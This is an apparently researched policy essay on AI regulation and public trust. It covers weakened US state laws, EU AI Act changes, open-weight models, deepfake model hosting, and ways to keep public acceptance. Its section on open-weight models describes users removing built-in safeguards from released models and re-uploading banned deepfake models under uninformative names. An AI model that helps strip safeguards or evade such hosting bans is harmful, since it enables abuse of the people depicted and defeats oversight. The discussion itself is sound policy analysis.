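The July regulation also strengthened parts of the AI Act. It banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, gave the AI Office responsibility for more systems and called on the Commission to give the office enough staff. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force. But employers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

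### How state laws became weaker

Before SB 53, California lawmakers passed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies and investors. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, then wrote the more modest SB 53, which lawmakers softened further before passing it.

An analysis by the California Legislature lists the changes to the bill. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protections. Companies had to report some kinds of incident only if they caused harm. They no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, though they must send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. The California State Assembly also records an exemption for false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

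Some of these changes are easy to defend. Detailed risk assessments could help rivals or hackers, and a company that makes an honest mistake about a new technology arguably shouldn't be fined for it. The lower maximum fine is harder to justify as protection for small firms, because the strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A $10 million fine would be at most 2 per cent of such a developer's yearly revenue.

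New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign a version that cut both maximums by 90 per cent and followed California's law more closely. Similar rules in both states save companies work, but New York also adopted California's low fines.

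Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while other companies wanted a single federal standard. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023, then told Congress in May 2025 that there was no need for it. By October 2026, leaders of some frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

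### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban from a larger bill. Republican lawmakers tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

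The draft bill from June 2026, which would override state laws for three years, is more of a compromise. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the bill targets state laws on the development of AI, so it would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than New York City's hiring law, which concerns how employers use software. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI twice a year. SB 53 has no such requirement, so developers could face stricter checks under the federal law than under the state laws it replaced.

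Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. No federal override has become law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each attempt since December 2025 and argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel a state's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

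Supporters of an override mainly argue that without one, companies would have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules, and that regulation could slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up. Following many sets of rules is a real burden, especially for small firms, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act are now so similar that complying with both shouldn't take much more work than complying with one.

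The argument about China resembles a company's worry that its rivals will cheat. A developer may accept a rule that binds all its American competitors but object if a Chinese competitor can ignore it, and American regulators can do little to reassure the developer about that. The argument is strongest against rules that would delay a model for months and weaker against SB 53, because publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents takes little time compared with training a model.

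In 2025, Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Campaign money can make politicians cautious even when it doesn't decide an election, but nobody has measured how much it changed any of these laws.

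### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

While politicians were softening AI laws, many Americans were organising against data centres. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In early 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres.

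These campaigns against data centres are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, and their success wouldn't make any developer test its models more carefully. But the campaigners express their anger at AI companies by speaking at council meetings, suing and lobbying for new laws, which they would have little reason to do if they thought public institutions were useless.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centres contributed, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the effect may have been small. Smith expects the result to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, while the states keep different rules for now.

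Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll in which most people wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling it. As in the surveys on AI and jobs, people had little confidence in politicians and wanted more regulation.

### What parliaments say about AI and work

When politicians in other countries talk about AI and work, they mostly treat AI as something to encourage. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches in many languages for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model's judgements of relevance matched a human reader's in 97.8 per cent of a main test sample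 and 85.8 per cent of a sample chosen to be difficult.

AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. About one speech in 520 therefore linked AI to work in 2023, compared with one in 175 in early 2026.

Chueri and Törnberg sorted the politicians' proposals into four kinds.

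| Proposal | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|
| Help companies and governments adopt AI, for example through investment | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate workers, for example through benefits or shorter hours | 2.3% |

Parties in every group rarely discussed compensation. This matters for trust because Levi and others expect people to turn against governments that let them bear the costs of new technology alone. Politicians may discuss compensation more once many people have lost their jobs, but by then it could be too late to prevent a loss of trust.

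Parties differed mainly in how they described AI. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented it as a threat to workers, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. A speech could do both. Social democrats described it as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often. Parties in government were more positive than parties in opposition, so some critics of AI might become less critical after winning an election.

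The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising, because earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for such parties. If these workers lose their jobs to AI, they could help elect politicians who want fewer limits on it, perhaps because they share those politicians' views on immigration. AI rules would then weaken even though few of these voters had asked for it. But this wouldn't happen everywhere. In the study of American layoff notices, counties that lost jobs moved slightly towards the Democrats.

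The speeches are weaker evidence about safety rules because Chueri and Törnberg left out speeches on AI safety that didn't mention work, and their data end before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Politicians may also vote differently from how they speak in debates.

### Whether distrust weakened the rules

Lawmakers didn't mention public distrust when they weakened or postponed these rules. They had little reason to mention it even if it influenced them, so the timing is better evidence. California softened SB 53 in the summer of 2025, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules. Few people had lost their jobs to AI by then, so the predicted anger had hardly begun.

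The main causes seem to have differed from place to place. In the EU, late standards and unprepared authorities would have made the original date difficult to keep even without lobbying. In California and New York, lower fines and narrower duties fit industry pressure better, because a shortage of inspectors would not explain the lower fines. Competition with China was a prominent argument in Washington, where it supported what many companies already wanted. New York City barely enforced its law, which weakened it without any action by politicians.

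Organised public opinion mostly opposed weakening AI rules. Unions fought the federal override, civil society groups demanded full enforcement of the AI Act, and worried voters may have helped elect a Congress more willing to regulate. The most forceful actions against AI companies came after a safety incident, when officials could expect public support.

Distrust might still have had an indirect effect. Voters who expect nothing from government may not notice when a legislature cuts a fine from $10 million to $1 million, which would make it easier for companies to win such cuts. None of the evidence tests this, and people could equally have missed the change because it was a technical detail in a long bill.

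A few years of small job losses also cannot show what a large shock would do. If AI put millions of people out of work, agencies already short of staff and experience would have to deal with the resulting anger. The slippery slope framework predicts that trust matters most when an authority is weak, as most AI regulators are today.

Declining trust could weaken some rules more than others. Few New York employers post bias audits now, so a fall in trust could reduce the number only slightly. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool is more vulnerable, because engineers will use it only if they trust the office to act on what they report.

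## Open-weight models and the limits of enforcement

If a government objects to a model that runs on a company's servers, it can order the company to change the model or switch it off. Such an order is much less effective once the developer has published the model's trained parameters, because everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy. Enforcement then also depends on the websites that host copies, the people who alter them, the programmers who build them into apps, and the users. Anyone with a copy can remove its built-in safeguards, which in one recent case cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026).

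Distrust of government should do the most harm among the users, who are hard to catch and gain nothing by complying.

A model is also harder to remove when more copies of it exist. Suppose that hosts have a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting any given copy, independently of the others. If there are ten copies, the chance that hosts delete all of them is only about 35 per cent.

### Altered language models

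Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.9 million models by July 2026, according to the nonprofit AI Forensics (2026). In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched the site for altered language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used keywords in several languages and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. An AI model then classified 3,471 of the 17,727 results as original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 as repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers.

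At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 per cent of the copies. Deleting an original therefore achieves little, while action against a few large redistributors would affect more of the supply. But although one of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, Garcia and colleagues say that other copies of those models survive.

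New software made the work easier in November 2025, and output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. The software is a better explanation for that increase than a sudden loss of trust in government.

The researchers also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used altered models. The AI classifier labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Nobody checked its labels against a human's, so all these counts are rough. Some people have ordinary reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

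*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found 11,598 altered models (under 2 per cent) among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the altered models as breaking its content policy.

### Models for making images of real people

Image models have caused more documented harm to individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024 on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In a hand-labelled set of about 2,000 models of real people, 96 per cent depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

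Civitai also let users offer payment for models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these public requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, some sexually explicit despite the site's rules.

In May 2025 Civitai lost its credit card processor (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it banned models of real people, partly, it said, because of new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It deleted at least 50,000 models, but users organised to save them, and a journalist later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model" (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

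At least a tenth of the deleted models had therefore survived. But someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would no longer find them, so the ban probably made casual misuse harder.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, traced what happened across eight hosting sites up to May 2026. They searched with 99 keywords and classified the results with an AI model, which was 90 per cent accurate on a sample of 500 that they checked by hand. They identified 23,947 harmful image models, but counted a model as harmful if any major site's policy prohibited or restricted its purpose. Their total therefore includes many models for making lawful pornography and many for drawing copyrighted characters.

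Only 935 of these models reproduced real people, whereas Civitai had 34,439 such models in 2024. The two studies searched differently, so the counts are not directly comparable, but Civitai's ban probably explains part of the difference.

An archive site with no published content policy held 8,318 of the harmful models, and the sites they came from had already banned 997 of them. Many models reached the archive in April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. Wang and colleagues want hosts to share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that a ban on one site prompts checks on the others. This would work best against exact copies, since repackaging a model changes its fingerprint.

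Hugging Face has acted more slowly than Civitai. In 2025, a journalist sent it links to models of real people, and it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Most of the users the journalist had identified appeared to still have their accounts, although some or all of their content was gone (Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*).

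In June 2026, AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine undressed her on request. A senator cited the finding in a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

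Hosting sites are companies, and like the large chemical companies they respond to threats to their business and reputation. Payment processors pushed Civitai into deleting tens of thousands of models, and that pressure didn't depend on anyone trusting the government. Civitai was already strict about images of child abuse, where the law and public opinion are both clear. Hawkins and colleagues note that it had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce such images.

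A host can also leave a country instead of obeying its laws. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 because of the UK's Online Safety Act. In its notice, reproduced in the forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai complained about age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The block applies only to users in Britain, so it doesn't protect people there from images that users abroad can still make of them.

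### Licences that nobody checks

Developers of open-weight models often try to control them through licences, some of which forbid harmful uses. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a project used a model, the programmers had dropped the model's restrictive conditions and released the result under a more permissive licence.

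Even simple licence conditions often go unmet. Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a model, provided that copies include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and other files on Hugging Face from major organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven, or 1.5 per cent, included both.

Companies with large legal departments presumably left out these notices because nobody was checking, not in protest. Compliance would have cost almost nothing. Widespread violation of a rule about open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that people reject the authority behind it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that rights holders who need compliance use contracts or control who can download a model, instead of relying on a label.

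### What worked against illegal file sharing

There are no good studies of whether people who respect AI regulators are less likely to tamper with a model's safeguards. The closest evidence is about illegal copying of music and television, which millions of people could also do at home with little risk.

In *Compliance with Intellectual Property Laws* (1996), Tyler argued that threats of punishment would do little to protect copyright, because the authorities could rarely catch people and few people thought private copying was wrong. He wanted lawmakers to build moral support for copyright law and to write it through procedures people considered fair.

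To deter file sharing, the American record industry sued more than 30,000 people from September 2003 onwards. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 per cent in the spring of 2003 to 14 per cent at the end of the year. Some may have stopped admitting it, but *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked what more than 2,000 people actually shared and also found a decline. Plenty of music remained available, though, because a network needs only a few people to offer each song.

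Sweden passed a law in April 2009 that made file sharers easier to identify. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) estimates that the law cut internet traffic by 16 per cent and raised music sales by 36 per cent in the first six months. After that the effect almost vanished, possibly because enforcement was weak. *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* (Svensson and Larsson, 2012) reports surveys of young Swedes from before and after the law. Fewer of them shared files afterwards, out of fear, but social norms against file sharing had not become stronger.

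Moral appeals have a poor record. In an experiment with 962 adults, Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024) found that a message appealing to people's better nature had no clear effect on their intention to pirate. Threatening messages reduced women's intention to pirate but increased men's.

Convenient legal services seem to have worked better against piracy. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher and colleagues, 2010) found that when the television network NBC took its programmes off Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, illegal downloads of them rose by about 11 per cent compared with programmes from other networks. The viewers who turned to illegal downloads had apparently been willing to pay when paying was easy.

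None of these studies isolates the effect of legitimacy. They fit Tyler's view that threats alone do not produce lasting compliance, but they give little support to the idea that officials can create a sense of duty by asking for it. They also do not suggest that a fall in trust would make much difference where most people already saw nothing wrong with breaking the rule.

File sharing differs from the misuse of open-weight models in two ways. First, a file sharer could get the same song legally, but a person who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful way to get one. A cheap, capable and safe model might attract people who use altered models out of convenience, but not people who want to do harm. Second, halving the number of file sharers roughly halves the damage they do, but a single user could cause a disaster with a sufficiently dangerous model.

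### American companies and Chinese models

Some of the most widely used open-weight models come from developers that American regulators cannot easily reach. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

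IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of the three companies that the committees studied:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to significant use. It said that replacing one of the models could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.
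- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the original.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises findings that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and work well. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and serve millions of customers.

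The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei telephone equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, build American alternatives, and introduce an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. DoorDash's answers weaken the warning about dependence, at least for that company. The committees also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

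Private companies in the United States may legally use Chinese models, as CDO Magazine noted in July, so none of this is evasion in the way that re-uploading banned models is. If Congress banned some of these uses, companies that continued could hide them fairly easily, as Anysphere's case suggests.

| Conduct | Usual legal position | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs a Chinese model | Lawful | Congress, by changing the law |
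| A programmer drops a model's licence conditions | Often a breach of the licence | The rights holder |
| A user re-uploads a banned model under another name | A breach of the host's rules, and sometimes a crime | The host, or the police |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent | A crime in a growing number of places | The police, usually after a complaint |

Americans' trust in their own institutions does not affect what Chinese developers such as Alibaba publish. Foreign developers obey American rules if they want American customers, investment or computer chips, and a company that gives its model away has less to lose than one that sells access to it. A government can still regulate the domestic companies that use the model, and their compliance may depend on trust.

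The supply of Chinese models could also shrink for reasons unrelated to American law. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to them. Companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

### Open-source models in the EU AI Act

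The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules are more lenient for open-source models unless they are very capable. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence, along with its parameters and information about its design, do not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

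The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the parameters. The exemption also requires an open licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its developer requires large commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Some recent Chinese licences contain this requirement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, so models released under them would lose the exemption.

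People who alter a model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under the guidelines, they count as the developer of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. An unemployed person who runs an altered model at home is therefore probably not breaking the AI Act, although they may be committing a crime under national law if they use it for fraud or abuse.

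The Act's prohibitions, including the new one on systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, cover open-source systems. Authorities can enforce this ban against companies and websites that offer such systems, but their best opportunity to reduce the risk from a very capable general-purpose model is before the developer releases it.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits. Independent researchers can study them closely without a company's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative if a dominant company raises its prices. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that restricting these models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments still allowed to use the best ones. That is a serious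 objection to a ban for people who fear that AI will leave workers with no leverage.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine, and found too little evidence of such risk for most kinds of misuse. The evidence on hacking has changed since then. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer is a competitor with an interest in such a finding, but the US government's standards institute also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks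 so far.

Restricting open models could reduce regulators' legitimacy. It would burden many harmless users, as Prohibition did, and benefit the largest AI companies. People who already suspected that regulators served those companies would have a new reason to think so. If foreign copies still circulated, people who obeyed the rule would see others break it unpunished, which Levi expects to weaken compliance.

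Sweden's experience with file sharing lends this argument some support, though nobody has tested it on AI. In June 2009, two months after the new copyright law took effect and a court convicted the people behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, the Pirate Party won 7 per cent of the Swedish vote in the European election. The backlash was brief, and the party won less than 1 per cent in the national election the following year.

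Regulators could also lose legitimacy by leaving open models unregulated. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. After a worse attack, people might well ask why their government had allowed such models to spread, and a ban then would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

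## Which policies and regulatory designs keep public acceptance?

A government that expects people to lose their jobs to AI can try to keep their trust by compensating them or giving them more say over the rules. It can also design AI safety rules that depend less on public trust. No government has tried either approach during a large wave of AI layoffs, so most of the evidence comes from other policies, such as aid after factory closures, pollution inspections and tax collection.

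### Compensation for lost jobs

In August 2009, workers at the Lindø shipyard in Denmark learned that it would close. The yard employed about 2,800 people, and the European Parliament put the direct job losses at around 2 per cent of the local workforce. *The Political Shadows of Industrial Job Displacements* (Etzerodt, 2024) compared changes in voting in the two hardest-hit municipalities, Odense and Kerteminde, with those in the rest of Denmark.

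At the 2011 election, the right-wing parties then in government did 2.8 percentage points worse in these two municipalities than expected from the trend elsewhere. The gap had halved by 2015, and by 2019 it was no longer statistically significant. Neither the populist right nor the far left gained votes. But Denmark's populist right party was a close ally of the government, so it was an unlikely choice for voters who wanted to punish ministers.

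The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps workers after large layoffs, contributed €20.4 million toward retraining 913 workers, or about €22,000 each, according to the European Commission. The workers spent four weeks identifying their skills, then trained for industries that local officials, unions and employers expected to grow, such as robotics. The programme ended with ten weeks of individual coaching.

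Local people seem to have credited the EU for the aid. In a 2012 interview, two union representatives said that politicians had visited the yard to express sympathy, but that ministers would not advance the money while the EU considered the application. One of them called it "a disgrace". Between 2007 and 2015, the share of people with a positive view of the EU rose by 12 to 15 percentage points more in the two municipalities than elsewhere. A national government may therefore gain little trust from aid that people think came from someone else.

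The aid may not be the reason the anger faded. The 913 participants made up less than half a per cent of the roughly 210,000 people in the two municipalities, far too few to raise approval of the EU by 12 points on their own, though their neighbours may have heard about the money. The European Commission also reports that within a couple of years, the area had gained more jobs than it lost in the closure, and people who find new work may forgive a government whether or not anyone retrained them. With only two municipalities affected, some other change in Odense, one of Denmark's largest cities, could have produced the same results. Etzerodt accepts that the study, an early draft, does not test the effect of the aid directly.

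Help can also arrive late. The training at Lindø began in May 2011, 21 months after the announcement. HowTheyVote.eu's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* records a more recent European Parliament vote on support for workers whose jobs are in imminent danger. Such support could shorten the wait.

Broader studies suggest that compensation reduces the political reaction to job losses without removing it. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that American voters turned against the sitting president where foreign competition had destroyed local jobs. Between 2000 and 2004, this shift was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. Etzerodt also cites Stephanie Rickard, who studied the fund that helped the Lindø workers and concluded that such aid might slightly reduce votes for protectionist parties but was unlikely to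 reverse a wider swing towards them.

Spending on a whole region can fail to win visible support. Cornwall and much of Wales received some of the most EU aid per person in Britain, yet Cornwall and Wales both voted to leave in 2016. A new road or business park may do less to change people's minds than a course they attended themselves, especially if they don't know who paid for the road.

Cutting support during a downturn seems to be a serious mistake. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) links British welfare cuts after 2010 to greater political dissatisfaction and more votes for the anti-EU party UKIP in the places that lost most. The Danish government halved the maximum period of unemployment benefit in 2010, while the shipyard was closing, which may have added to the anger there.

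None of these studies measured whether people obeyed rules. Moran Bodas and Kobi Peleg came closer with an Israeli survey at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, though it measured only intentions. About 94 per cent of respondents said they would obey an order to isolate if the state replaced their lost wages, but only about 57 per cent said they would if it did not. Replacing wages made that particular rule cheaper to obey, whereas supporting laid-off workers doesn't make safety tests cheaper for AI companies. Such support could protect AI rules mainly by making voters less likely to elect politicians who would weaken them.

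Money also replaces only part of what people lose if, as Jacobs argues, they value work for purpose and companionship as well as pay. Retraining can lead to another job, but planners have to guess which jobs will last, as the Danish officials did when they guessed that robotics would grow. AI is now improving so fast that a worker could finish a two-year course and find that AI can already do the job they trained for.

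### A say in how the rules are made

Abiri proposes three principles for making people accept the power that AI systems and their developers have over them:

- Integration means making the rules in places that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as a parliament or a public agency. A company that writes its own rules for its model has no such standing, however sensible the rules are.
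- Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people in that country know and trust. A regulator might publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its terms the same from year to year, and list every change with the reason for it.
- Contestation means giving people a real chance to challenge a decision. Someone rejected by hiring software should be able to get an impartial review by a fixed date, an explanation, and a correction if the software was wrong.

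To put the first principle into practice, Abiri suggests adapting Anthropic's use of a written "constitution" to guide how a model behaves. The public would write the constitution through its own institutions, and auditors could then check the model against it. Countries could add their own rules, since few people would accept a single worldwide text as theirs.

Abiri argues for these principles from political theory and legal scholarship but has not tested them. One study that Abiri cites found that people in China saw a policy as more legitimate if officials had followed proper legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship. Neutral and respectful treatment had a larger effect than following legal forms did. Good procedure can therefore win acceptance even for a bad rule, and a government could use it to make a weak AI law look strong.

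Abiri warns about procedures that exist only for show. Meta's Oversight Board publishes reasoned decisions about which posts Facebook and Instagram should remove, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public debate. Reviewers also need access to the evidence and the power to change the result. If appeals never succeed, people learn that the process is only for show.

The right to challenge a decision would help someone wrongly rejected for a job by software more than someone whose job no longer exists. An employer who replaces staff with AI has usually broken no rule, so a reviewer would have nothing to correct. Those workers would need a say earlier, when politicians decide how fast companies may introduce the technology and who pays for the consequences.

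Citizens' assemblies are one way to give the public a say in regulation. Organisers pick members at random, so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Abiri thinks such assemblies could help write rules for AI. But an assembly may have 100 members in a country of millions, so its effect on public trust depends almost entirely on people who didn't take part.

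Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023), in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, ran an online experiment on 3,102 Belgians to test how advice from an assembly affects reactions to government decisions. Compared with when politicians decided alone, political support was higher if the government adopted the assembly's recommendations in full, but lower if it did not adopt them.

After the yellow vest protests in France, President Macron set up a climate convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". When they suggested cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, he rejected the idea within days. The government weakened other proposals, and in February 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

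People are also reluctant to accept a decision they dislike, even when the process is fair. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports many experiments in which fair procedures made some difference, but whether people liked the outcome mattered much more. In an earlier experiment in Swedish schools, Esaiasson and others found that taking part personally did the most to make a decision seem legitimate, and an assembly cannot offer that to the general public.

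Public support that a citizens' assembly creates may not last. In 2004, an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58 per cent of voters backed it in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 per cent did.

An assembly on AI could still be useful for questions of value, such as how much risk justifies delaying a product that many people want. But a government should set one up only if it is willing to act on an answer that AI companies dislike.

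### Persuasion first, penalties later

The best-known design for winning companies' cooperation is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes it as a pyramid. At the bottom, officials advise and persuade. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up through negotiated settlements, warnings and administrative penalties, civil penalties, and criminal prosecution. At the top, they revoke its licence to operate. They move back down when the company starts to cooperate.

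The threat of harsher penalties is meant to give companies a reason to cooperate early. Ayres and Braithwaite also expected punishment to seem fairer when officials had tried persuasion first, and therefore to do less damage to a company's sense of duty.

When penalties escalate, each fine must be larger than what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety test saves a company 10, and that the regulator always finds out and responds with a warning the first time, a fine of 15 the second time and a fine of 40 the third. A company that starts testing after the warning keeps the 10 it saved. If it skips a second test, it has saved 20 but paid 15, which leaves it with only 5. If the first fine were 5 instead, skipping the second test would leave it with 15, so it would have a reason to skip again.

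California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, so it has no sanction severe enough for the largest developers. The European Commission has one, because it can recall a model.

The example also shows that starting with persuasion lets the first violation go unpunished. That is tolerable for a late report but dangerous when the violation involves a test meant to prevent a disaster. Ayres and Braithwaite treated persuasion as the normal starting point but allowed exceptions, so an AI regulator could begin higher up the pyramid for the most dangerous violations.

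The evidence for persuasion is mixed. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes later complied better if their managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already trying hardest.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when American industrial plants kept promises to police their own air pollution. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without being explicitly threatened. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. Their findings support a gentle approach backed by regular inspections, but give little reason to think that cooperation reforms the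 worst offenders.

Critics such as Steve Tombs and David Whyte object that quiet negotiation hides a conflict between profit and the public interest. Officials who deal with the same few companies for years may also come to share their views. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in the negotiations. Parker complains that regulators often leave those groups out and simply approve companies' own plans for managing risk. The same could happen under laws that let AI developers write their own safety frameworks. If workers already suspect that regulators serve the AI industry, private negotiations between the two will not reassure them.

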